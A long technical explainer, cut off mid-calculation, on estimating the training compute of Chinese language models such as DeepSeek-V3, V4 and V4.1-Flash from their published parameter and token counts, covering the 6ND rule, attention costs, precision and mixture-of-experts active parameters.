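# Estimating the training compute of Chinese AI models from released weights and token counts

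## What outsiders can see of a Chinese training run

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computer chips perform in training an AI model. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI rarely publish a figure for it. Many of them do publish the trained model itself and the amount of data they trained it on, and from those two facts an outsider can work out a rough figure. For DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024, the calculation fits on one line:

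6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Both inputs come from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 150 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's.

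### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Models that accept images turn those into tokens too.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOP per second, which looks almost the same in print, measures the speed of a chip.) Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP. It ignores precision, so an operation on coarse 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits, which chips process faster. Two runs with the same FLOP total can therefore differ a good deal in cost.

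In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Post-training follows and has usually involved far less data. It starts with fine-tuning on example answers, then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Between the two stages, DeepSeek extended V3's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000.

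DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but the calculation above uses only the 37 billion "active" parameters that process any given token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". Analysts call this calculation a 6ND estimate, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

"Open weights" means that people can download a model's trained parameters, but the developer may not have released the training data, the training code or the filtering procedures. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, uses the term this way and also applies it to models whose parameters people can run locally.

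### What a release contains

*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' source code and weights. The weights come with a small configuration file that describes the architecture, including the number of layers, their width and the number of experts. An outsider can use these details to check the parameter count the developer reports.

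Alibaba released Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B in August 2026. Its model card, the page of documentation that accompanies the weights, lists 92 layers of 512 experts each, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and an expert dimension of 2,048. If each expert consists of three 8,192 by 2,048 matrices, the usual design, it has about 50 million parameters. The experts across all 92 layers then total 2.37 trillion parameters, nearly all of the advertised 2.4 trillion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence for Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, taking its layer structure from the released configuration.

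The released files don't include the number of training tokens, so it has to come from the developer, normally in a technical report. Moonshot published its token count in *Kimi K2* (2025), and DeepSeek published its counts in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Stated training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion |
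| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | none on the model card |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 8 billion when reading a prompt, 16 billion when writing | 45 trillion, text and images |

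The inputs in the last two rows are less convenient. DeepSeek gives two active parameter counts for V4.1-Flash, both describing the finished model in use, so an estimator has to decide which one applies to training. The card for Qwen3.8 gives N but not D, so training compute can't be calculated from it. Even releasing the weights was a change for Alibaba, which had recently kept its most capable models to itself and offered the Max line only through its own services, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a newsletter report on the launch.

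The token count, D, is also harder to verify than the parameter count. DeepSeek's technical report lists 284 billion parameters for V4-Flash, while the model card that DeepSeek (2026) issued in April lists 285 billion. Outsiders can check the parameter count by downloading the weights, but they have no way to count the 33 trillion tokens used to train V4-Pro.

Most of what developers withhold concerns hardware: which chips they used, how many, for how long and at what total cost. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores companies on such disclosures, giving one point or none per item. Its *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the Qwen3 models the point for data size, since Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion tokens, but none for the compute of the final run, compute including research, training duration or hardware. DeepSeek's model card for V4 similarly covers architecture,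 licence and broad categories of data, but omits training chips, run length and cost.

V3 was an exception. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour) on Nvidia H800 chips, and that pre-training ran for just under two months on a cluster of 2,048 of them. It also gave chip counts and hours for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* awards points for duration and hardware but none for compute, because DeepSeek never stated a FLOP figure. Such disclosures are valuable mainly because they allow a second estimate, based on hardware, to compare with the one based on weights and token counts. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* has no table of GPU-hours like V3's.

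Companies outside China are also secretive about compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covers companies worldwide, found training compute among the subjects they disclose least about, and their average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Outsiders have even less information when a company also keeps its weights closed. Epoch AI had to estimate the compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, and it labels the result speculative. Training compute is much easier to estimate for an open-weight Chinese model with a stated token count.

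### Who makes the estimates, and what for

Epoch AI, founded in 2021, does most of this work. Its public database covers more than 3,700 models, by its current count, dating back to 1950. Each record lists the model's training compute, parameters, dataset size and hardware where Epoch can establish them, with notes on the supporting evidence. Epoch runs an automated search for new models every week and aims to add major ones within two weeks of release. It updates the database daily, and anyone can download all of it and reuse it freely under its licence (Epoch AI, *Data on AI Models*, 2025).

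When a developer states its training compute, Epoch copies the figure. Otherwise it usually either multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran and their peak speed, then discounts for utilization (the share of that peak a real run achieves), or counts the operations from the model's architecture and data, which is where 6ND comes from. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because developers seldom report utilization and the typical range for large runs, 30 to 50 percent, is wide. When neither method works, it sometimes infers compute from the model's benchmark scores, which are much weaker evidence.

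Epoch grades its confidence in every record. "Confident" means that Epoch puts 90 percent odds on the true value lying within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and about 30 for "Speculative". For V3, a factor of 3 either side of the estimate gives a range of 1.1 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. "Confident" is the narrowest grade, but when a developer publishes both parameters and tokens, as DeepSeek did, the real error in the pre-training figure is probably much smaller than a factor of 3.

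The Stanford transparency project and academics who study architectures also use these disclosures, as do policy analysts who follow the competition between China and the United States. The analysts can use them to compare countries. Using a January 2025 snapshot of its database, Epoch found that the compute behind the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold a year for the largest models from elsewhere. Epoch adds that its coverage of Chinese models may be less complete, though it thinks the gaps are small at the frontier.

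Export controls are another reason to estimate training compute. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China in October 2022, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts, and analysts want to know whether Chinese developers have trained smaller models as a result. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as "compute-poor" and reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Spending figures exist for only a few companies, but anyone can run the 6ND calculation on any model with a published size and token total. Laws and regulations also set compute thresholds, such as the 10^26 operations in a US export rule that has since been rescinded.

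### The pre-training run, the final training run and development compute

People use "training compute" for three different amounts, and much of the confusion about Chinese models comes from mixing them up.

A 6ND estimate covers only the pre-training run, because D counts pre-training tokens. The final training run includes everything that produced the released model, including post-training. For V3, pre-training took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 96 percent, so the difference is small. Lengthening the context window took 119,000 GPU-hours and post-training took 5,000.

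That ratio has not held for later models. Stanford CRFM counts another 147,000 GPU-hours for turning V3's base model into R1, which comes to the $294,000 reported for R1 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. For V4, DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics and coding. It then trained a single model to match all the specialists. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek says it progressively increased the data, tasks and rollouts (the answers or action sequences that a model generates during reinforcement learning). D does not include any of this post-training, so the 6ND estimate for either model would be the same whether post-training added 1 percent or 50 percent to the compute.

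Published estimates do not all count the same stages as training compute, even within one institute. Epoch's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from training compute. Denain and Wu (2026) count pre-training and post-training together in the Epoch newsletter article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

Development compute is the largest of the three amounts. It includes the final training run and all the research behind it: small-scale trial runs, failed runs, generation of training data, and models the company never released. The much-quoted $5.576 million for DeepSeek's V3 is an estimate of what the final training run would have cost on rented chips, at an assumed $2 for each of its 2.788 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek states directly after these figures that they exclude earlier research and ablation experiments, which change or remove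 one component to see what it contributes. It has not published the development total.

Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those sums with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company had released. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. These figures cover a whole company's spending over about a year, so they do not convert directly into a multiplier for any one model. Final runs may also account for a higher share of FLOP than of spending, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a carefully tuned final run does.

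Denain and Wu note that people who discuss compute thresholds, or the cost of training a frontier model, often mean the final training run. A 6ND estimate of that run leaves out any compute used in post-training.

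## The formula of six operations per parameter per token

In a 6ND estimate, the developer supplies the parameter count N and the token count D. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic operations that training performs on each parameter for each token.

### Where the 6 comes from

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices. The software represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by the matrices in every layer. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which adds the product to a running total. That is 2 FLOP per parameter, so running one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP. This computation is called the forward pass, and it produces a prediction of the next token.

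The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It requires two more multiplications of the same size at every matrix. One calculates how the error depends on the matrix's parameters, which determines how to adjust them. The other calculates how the error depends on the matrix's input, which is used to calculate the adjustments in the layer below. Together they take 4N operations per token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists these three multiplications (one forward, two backward) for each of the model's linear layers. With the forward pass's 2N, the total is 6N per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

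The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which measured how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and compute grow. The paper gives the rule as C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of training steps, so BS is the number of tokens processed. Its models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most processed 1,024 tokens at a time. The rule leaves out several computations that were safe to ignore at that scale but need checking for current Chinese models.

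### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

For DeepSeek-V3, the steps are:

- Forward pass: 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion FLOP per token
- Backward pass: 4 × 37 billion = 148 billion FLOP per token
- Both passes: 222 billion FLOP per token
- Whole run: 222 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff about the hardware behind the model, gives a figure of about 250 billion FLOP per token for training on sequences of 4,096 tokens. At that rate, the whole run would have taken 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13 percent more than the 6ND estimate.

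Attention explains the gap. Attention is the part of the model in which each token draws information from the tokens before it. It has matrices of its own, which N includes. But it also multiplies the tokens' numbers by one another, and since that step uses no parameters, 6ND misses it. The published settings are enough to calculate the cost. V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. For every earlier token, a head compares two lists of 192 numbers and then adds up a weighted list of 128 numbers, so one layer spends 2 × 128 × (192 + 128) = 81,920 FLOP. The average token in a 4,096-token sequence has about 2,048 tokens before it:

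81,920 × 2,048 × 61 layers × 3 (forward and backward) ≈ 31 billion FLOP per token

Adding 31 billion to 222 billion gives 253 billion, very close to DeepSeek's figure.

The same paper allows a second check. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day at 385 trillion FLOP per second each, or 250 billion FLOP per token. They also give a rate of 432 trillion, or 280 billion per token. The higher rate counts the full attention matrix, while the lower one leaves out the half that training masks to stop tokens from attending to later ones. The two halves are the same size, so the difference of 30 billion is also the compute for the half that the model uses. Subtracting it from 250 billion leaves about 219 billion for the parameters, which matches 6N to within the rounding of "37 billion". DeepSeek probably derived these rates from an operation count and measured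 time, so the check shows how DeepSeek counts operations but doesn't independently measure what the chips did.

The paper's figures for other companies' models are less dependable. It lists 394 billion FLOP per token for Alibaba's Qwen-72B, which uses all of its parameters on every token. That is less than the 432 billion the formula gives (6 × 72 billion), although attention should make the figure higher. The paper doesn't show the calculation.

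### Longer sequences

Kaplan and colleagues deliberately dropped the attention term. In a standard model of their period, the ratio of the attention term to the parameter term was the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token). For a model with a width of 1,600 and a context length of 1,024 tokens, that ratio is about 5 percent.

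The shortcut also gives 5 percent for V3, which is 7,168 wide and was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The true figure is 14 percent, because V3's attention heads are together much wider than the model itself and its mixture-of-experts design keeps N small. For mixture-of-experts models, calculating attention from the configuration file is therefore more reliable than using the shortcut.

Sequence length is the bigger problem, because ordinary attention takes twice as much compute per token when the sequence doubles, while the parameter term stays the same. The table extends the V3 calculation to the four sequence lengths that DeepSeek used in training V4, and compares it with V4-Pro's attention design at the two lengths where V4-Pro used sparse attention. All figures are FLOP per training token, calculated from the published layer settings.

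| Sequence length | Attention as in V3 | Relative to V3's 6N (222 billion) | Attention as in V4-Pro | Relative to V4-Pro's 6N (294 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 31 billion | 14% | | |
| 16,000 | 120 billion | 55% | | |
| 64,000 | 490 billion | 220% | 50 billion | 17% |
| 1 million | 7,900 billion | 3,500% | 320 billion | 110% |

With V3's attention, training on million-token sequences would take about 36 times as much compute per token as 6N gives. V3 never trained at that length, but after pre-training its context window was lengthened over 1,000 steps on sequences of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on sequences of 128,000. These steps covered about 126 billion tokens. Counting attention, this stage took roughly 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly four times the 6N estimate. It adds only about 3 percent to the pre-training total because it was so short.

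V4 uses far less compute for attention because each token attends to far fewer entries. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model's layers alternate between two designs. The first merges every 4 tokens into one entry, then uses a small "indexer" to score all the earlier entries and select the top 1,024 for the full attention calculation. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and each token attends to all of them. In both designs, a token also attends to the previous 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the full calculation therefore covers about a thousand entries in the first design and at most about 8,000 in the second.

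The indexer's compute still grows with sequence length because it has to score every earlier entry. At a million tokens, it accounts for around 60 percent of V4-Pro's attention compute. The table probably overstates the indexer's compute, since it assumes as complete a backward pass for the indexer as for the rest of the model. Even so, 6N alone would miss about half of the compute on a million-token sequence.

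The effect on the whole run depends on how many tokens the model saw at each length, a schedule DeepSeek doesn't give for V4 but does give for its successor. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports training at a length of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion tokens, then at 1 million for the remaining 11 trillion. If N is 16 billion, the published settings imply that attention adds about 15 percent to 6N in the first period and roughly 100 percent in the second, or about 35 percent over the whole run.

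That 35 percent is an upper limit. A million-token training sequence usually contains many separate documents, and DeepSeek blocked attention between them for both V4 and V4.1-Flash. A token in a 5,000-token article can therefore attend to at most 5,000 tokens, however long the full sequence is. (V3 had no such restriction, so the simple average of 2,048 earlier tokens works there.) Without the distribution of document lengths, an outsider can't say how far below 35 percent the real figure is.

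DeepSeek's efficiency claims sound better than these numbers, but they describe generating text rather than training. V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more FLOP to generate a token with 1 million tokens of context than with 4,000. Part of that efficiency comes from restricting most of the later indexers to a shortlist, which DeepSeek introduced in post-training, so the pre-training tokens still went through the full scoring.

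### Embedding tables

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers by copying a row from an embedding table, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Copying a row involves no multiplication, so Epoch AI counts it as zero FLOP. At the end, the model multiplies the final list by an output matrix of the same size as the table to get a score for every possible next token, so the output matrix's parameters belong in N.

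*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary parameters out of N, whereas DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters. Both then multiplied N by 6. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) avoids this choice by calculating the forward pass's compute with separate terms for the main parameters, attention and the output matrix.

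Whether to count the vocabulary parameters matters more for small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compares conventions for counting parameters on a series of models. Leaving out the vocabulary parameters understates the size of a 5-million-parameter model by 93.5 percent and that of a 902-million-parameter model by 8.4 percent.

The error shrinks to a few percent at the scale of the Chinese frontier models. V3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 7,168, so each table holds about 0.9 billion parameters. Wrongly counting the input table would inflate N by 2.5 percent. For V4-Flash, which is narrower but has only 13 billion active parameters, the error would be about 4 percent.

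V4.1-Flash has a lookup memory, called Engram, with 196 billion parameters. Each token retrieves about 12,000 of them, based on the few tokens before it. Adding all 196 billion to N would multiply the compute estimate by 13, even though the lookups involve almost no arithmetic.

### Extra prediction modules

During pre-training, V3 predicted the next two tokens at every position. A small extra module made the second prediction, using one more layer, a matrix that combined its inputs and a second pass through the output matrix. DeepSeek says users can discard the module when running the model, so the 37 billion active parameters presumably exclude it.

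If the module's layer resembles the model's other expert layers, it adds about 1.6 billion parameters per token, more than half of them in the output matrix. This adds 10 billion FLOP per token, or between 4 and 5 percent of 6N. DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion also seems to exclude the module, since parameters and attention already account for the full amount. With attention and the module included, V3's pre-training takes about 263 billion FLOP per token and 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, 18 percent above the simple estimate.

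V4 kept the same arrangement. V4.1-Flash dropped it, and DeepSeek instead trained a separate prediction module after pre-training, while keeping the main model fixed. The rule of 6 doesn't apply to fixed parameters. If nothing below them needs adjusting either, they are used only in the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The same applies to V4.1-Flash's vision encoder, which processes images, because DeepSeek kept most of it frozen until the run had passed 28 trillion tokens.

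### Work done twice

The backward pass needs many of the intermediate results, or activations, from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. A developer who recalculated everything would run the forward pass twice and use 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a third more than the formula's 6.

Estimates of training compute normally leave out this repeated work because it only saves memory and adds nothing to the model. The distinction matters when an analyst estimates compute from hardware data, because a chip's activity counters would include the repeated operations that 6ND excludes.

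DeepSeek repeated very little computation when training V3. It recalculated some normalization and activation-function steps, which take little compute, and the multiplications by one group of attention matrices. By the published dimensions, those matrices contain about 3.3 billion parameters, so repeating the multiplications at 2 FLOP per parameter per token adds about 3 percent to 6N. For V4, DeepSeek says it avoided repeating compute-intensive operations.

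V4 also did extra work when training became unstable. The software rolled training back a short way and switched to a mode that chose experts in advance using slightly older parameters. This mode required an additional forward pass over the data and made training take about 20 percent longer while it was on. DeepSeek calls the overall overhead negligible but doesn't say how often the mode ran.

The formula also leaves out the optimizer, the procedure that turns the results of the backward pass into parameter changes. Traditional optimizers do a few operations per parameter per step, which is trivial when a step covers millions of tokens. V4 uses a more compute-intensive optimizer called Muon, which runs ten rounds of matrix multiplication on each matrix and applies to all 1.6 trillion parameters, not just the active ones. Spread over the 94.4 million tokens in a V4-Pro batch, this still comes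 to about 2.5 billion FLOP per token, less than 1 percent of 6N.

### Sixteen, eight and four bits

The figures so far ignore precision, as Epoch's do, so V3's would still be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if DeepSeek had trained it entirely in 16 bits. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, which in theory runs twice as fast as 16-bit. It kept attention, the output matrix and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision.

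DeepSeek has begun to account for numerical precision in its charts. The chart of inference compute in the V4.1-Flash report weights 16-bit operations by 1, 8-bit by 0.5 and 4-bit by 0.25.

Applying those weights to V3's training cuts the parameter term from 222 billion to about 114 billion FLOP per token, since nearly all of it used 8 bits. Attention stays at 31 billion, so the total drops from 253 billion to roughly 145 billion. The estimate for the whole run falls from 3.7 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit equivalents, although the model, the data and the chips' work are the same in both cases.

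So the two measures can rank training runs differently. Suppose two developers rent the same chips for the same number of hours, and one trains in 16 bits and the other in 8. The second could perform up to twice as many operations, so its training compute would be up to twice as high by Epoch's method. By the weighted measure, the two would be equal. The unweighted count is a better guide to how large a model is and how much data it was trained on, while the weighted count is better for questions about how much hardware a developer needed, such as whether export controls have held it back.

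Utilization is also ambiguous because it depends on which peak speed it is measured against. Zhao and colleagues report that V3's training achieved 39 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak. Measured against an 8-bit peak twice as high, the same run achieved under 20 percent.

Weighted figures are also hard to compare with each other. The V4 report states that V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many FLOP per token as its predecessor V3.2 at a million tokens of context. It measures in 8-bit equivalents, so its absolute numbers are twice what they would be on V4.1-Flash's 16-bit scale. The weights also don't always match real speeds. The V4 report notes that existing hardware multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers. Both reports' charts describe a finished model generating text, so their ratios don't apply to a 6ND estimate of training.

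## Counting active parameters in mixture-of-experts models

Attention, embedding tables and prediction modules usually change a 6ND estimate by somewhere between a few percent and a few tens of percent. Using the wrong parameter count can change it by a factor of more than 30. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and its 33 trillion training tokens, the two possible counts give:

- Active parameters: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP
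- Total parameters: 6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion = 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Counting only active parameters gives the correct compute estimate for V4-Pro, just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. Using total parameters would put it at almost two-thirds of the estimate for Grok 4.

### How a layer routes a token

Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts.

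V4-Pro has 384 "routed" experts in each layer, plus one "shared" expert. When a token reaches the layer:

1. A small matrix called the router gives each of the 384 experts a score for this token.
2. The software picks the six experts with the highest scores, after small adjustments that steer tokens away from overloaded experts.
3. The six experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.
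4. The shared expert, which processes every token, adds its own output.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the first three layers assign each token to experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity. They still assign six experts per token, so the amount of arithmetic is the same.

The token doesn't pass through the other 378 experts, so they don't contribute to the prediction, and the backward pass doesn't calculate any adjustments for them from this token. The 6 FLOP per parameter therefore apply only to the experts that the token passed through.

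Although training adjusted all of the model's parameters, the compute estimate counts only the active ones because each routed expert processes only a fraction of the tokens. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each routed expert processes 6 out of every 384 tokens, or about 520 billion of the 33 trillion. Running 384 experts on 1/64 of the tokens each takes the same compute as running six experts on all the tokens. An estimate based on total parameters assumes that every expert processed all 33 trillion.

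*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, uses the same accounting. It states that the activated parameters determine training FLOP, and describes the inactive ones as a "free" budget for making a model larger without more computation. The chips still need enough memory to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters.

### Recounting V4-Pro from its configuration

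An analyst can check V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters against its configuration file, just as with a model's total. SemiAnalysis' reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists the main values. The model has 61 layers, a hidden size (width) of 7,168, and an inner width of 3,072 for each expert.

An expert consists of three matrices. Two of them expand the list from 7,168 numbers to 3,072 intermediate values each (in fact a reduction here, since the experts are narrow), and the third converts the result back to 7,168. That gives:

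3 × 7,168 × 3,072 = 66 million parameters per expert

The model has 385 experts in each of 61 layers, and together they hold 1.55 trillion parameters. Each token uses seven experts per layer, which total 28 billion parameters across all layers. Most of the other active parameters, about 21 billion in all, are in attention.

V4-Pro's attention is unusually large, with about 19.5 billion parameters across 61 layers, all of which are used for every token. Each layer has 128 heads that each work with 512 numbers, for a total of 65,536 numbers per token. One pair of matrices, with 112 million parameters, converts the token's 7,168 numbers to 1,536 and then to 65,536. To produce the output, one set of matrices reduces the 65,536 numbers to 16,384 and another reduces those to 7,168, which adds 185 million parameters. The matrices that compress earlier tokens and choose among them add between 11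 million and 35 million, depending on which of the two attention designs the layer uses.

| Part of V4-Pro | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routed experts | 1,547.4 | 24.2 |
| Shared experts | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention matrices | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Output matrix | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Routers and connections between layers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Input embedding table | 0.9 | 0 |
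| Sum | 1,573 | 48.9 |

The active parameters add up to 48.9 billion, close to DeepSeek's figure of 49 billion. The experts make up almost 99 percent of the total parameters but only 58 percent of the active ones, so counting only the experts would give a training compute estimate that is far too low. Omitting just the shared experts would lower N by 8 percent.

The total of 1,573 billion parameters rounds to the advertised 1.6 trillion. So does the total of about 1,599 billion that includes the extra prediction module, which has a full set of 385 experts. DeepSeek states the size of V4-Flash more precisely, as 284 billion. The same calculation for V4-Flash gives 284.3 billion without the module and 291 billion with it, so DeepSeek's totals appear to leave the module out.

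A model's total parameter count can also change after pre-training. SemiAnalysis notes that the version of V4-Pro that DeepSeek released in August 2026 is listed at 1.7 trillion parameters. That version includes an added module that speeds up text generation by drafting several tokens ahead, and the added parameters don't indicate how much compute the original pre-training run used.

### Two active counts for V4.1-Flash

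The two active counts that DeepSeek (2026) announced for V4.1-Flash, 8 billion for input and 16 billion for output, lead to very different estimates for its 45 trillion training tokens:

- 6 × 8 billion × 45 trillion = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion = 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

For pre-training, 16 billion is the right choice. The reason lies in how the model reads a prompt.

V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and DeepSeek calls the first 20 the encoder and the last 20 the decoder. The dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* imply that the encoder has about 7.9 billion active parameters and that all 40 layers plus the output matrix have 16.1 billion. (This assumes the vocabulary is the same size as V4's.) The lower count therefore describes a token that goes through only the encoder.

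Most prompt tokens can stop after the encoder because the model has nothing to predict until it reaches the end of the prompt. The earlier tokens only need to add entries to the key-value cache, a stored record that later tokens use through attention. In an ordinary model, every layer makes its own cache entries from its own input, so a prompt token has to pass through all the layers. V4.1-Flash instead makes the decoder's long-range entries from the encoder's final output. To build the decoder's short-range record of the most recent tokens, DeepSeek also runs the last 128 tokens of the prompt through the decoder.

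This shortcut doesn't work for pre-training on text, because the model predicts the next token at every position from the output of the last layer. Each training token therefore has to go through all 40 layers in both the forward and backward passes.

*You Only Cache Once* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes the earlier design that inspired DeepSeek's, makes the same distinction. The upper half of its model reuses a cache made by the lower half. The paper presents the early exit as a way to speed up reading a prompt, but the model still uses the final layer's output to predict a token.

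The compute a model uses to read a prompt is a poor guide to the compute used to train it. *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) presents a method that makes existing models skip most of the computation in their upper layers for most prompt tokens and predicts the missing cache entries with a formula fitted to sample text. On Alibaba's 64-layer Qwen3.8-27B, the method sped up prompt reading by a factor of 1.25 to 1.31 with no further training. It reduced the number of parameters used on most prompt tokens after pre-training had ended, so the pre-training compute was unchanged.

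Image tokens might be a small exception. V4.1-Flash takes images as input but generates only text, so it may not need predictions at image positions, and a developer could in principle skip much of the decoder there. DeepSeek doesn't describe doing this. One-eighth of the training tokens came from multimodal data, which contains a lot of text. Even if DeepSeek had skipped the decoder for that entire eighth, the estimate would fall by only 6 percent, to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

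The lower count matters more in post-training, where a model reads long prompts and learns mainly from its own answers. DeepSeek says it simulated the prompt-reading shortcut at that stage.

DeepSeek's report also lists V4.1-Flash's base model as having a quarter of the activated parameters of V4-Pro's, which could mislead an estimator. A quarter of V4-Pro's 49 billion is about 12 billion, halfway between the two published counts, perhaps because DeepSeek averaged them. A compute estimate based on that fraction would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter too low.

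### Parameters that a model looks up

V4.1-Flash's Engram memory stores lists of numbers in a table for sequences of two to four tokens. When the model reads a token, a hash function turns the sequence ending at that token into a position in the table, and the software copies the entry at that position.

The published settings account for the memory's 196 billion parameters. There are two Engram modules, each with eight tables for each of the three sequence lengths, which makes 48 tables. Each table has about 16 million entries of 256 numbers:

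48 × 16 million × 256 ≈ 196 billion parameters

For each token, the model reads one entry from each table, multiplies the entries by ordinary matrices, and adds the result to its main calculation. These matrices have roughly 0.3 billion parameters, which count toward N and are already included in the 16.1 billion above.

Cheng and colleagues increased a model's total size without increasing its estimated training compute. They took a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion total and 568 million active parameters, attached Engram tables of different sizes and trained each version on 100 billion tokens. The largest table added about 13 billion parameters, making the model more than five times as large, but the 6ND estimate stayed at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The model's predictions kept improving as the table grew.

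Developers therefore have a good reason to add lookup parameters, and DeepSeek isn't the only one interested. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies a similar memory for Alibaba's Qwen models and describes the compute it adds per token as negligible. As more models adopt lookup tables, total parameter counts will become an even worse guide to training compute.

### When the active count varies from token to token

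Unlike V4-Pro, LongCat-Flash uses a number of parameters that varies from token to token. Meituan, a Chinese food delivery and services company, released this 560-billion-parameter model in 2025. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives a range of 18.6 to 31.3 billion active parameters per token, with an average of about 27 billion.

The active parameter count varies because each layer has 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return the token unchanged, alongside 512 real experts. The router picks 12 experts for each token from the combined pool, so it can give difficult tokens more real experts than easy ones.

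The configuration reproduces the published range. A real expert has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 37.7 million parameters, so picking one more real expert in each of the 28 layers adds 1.06 billion:

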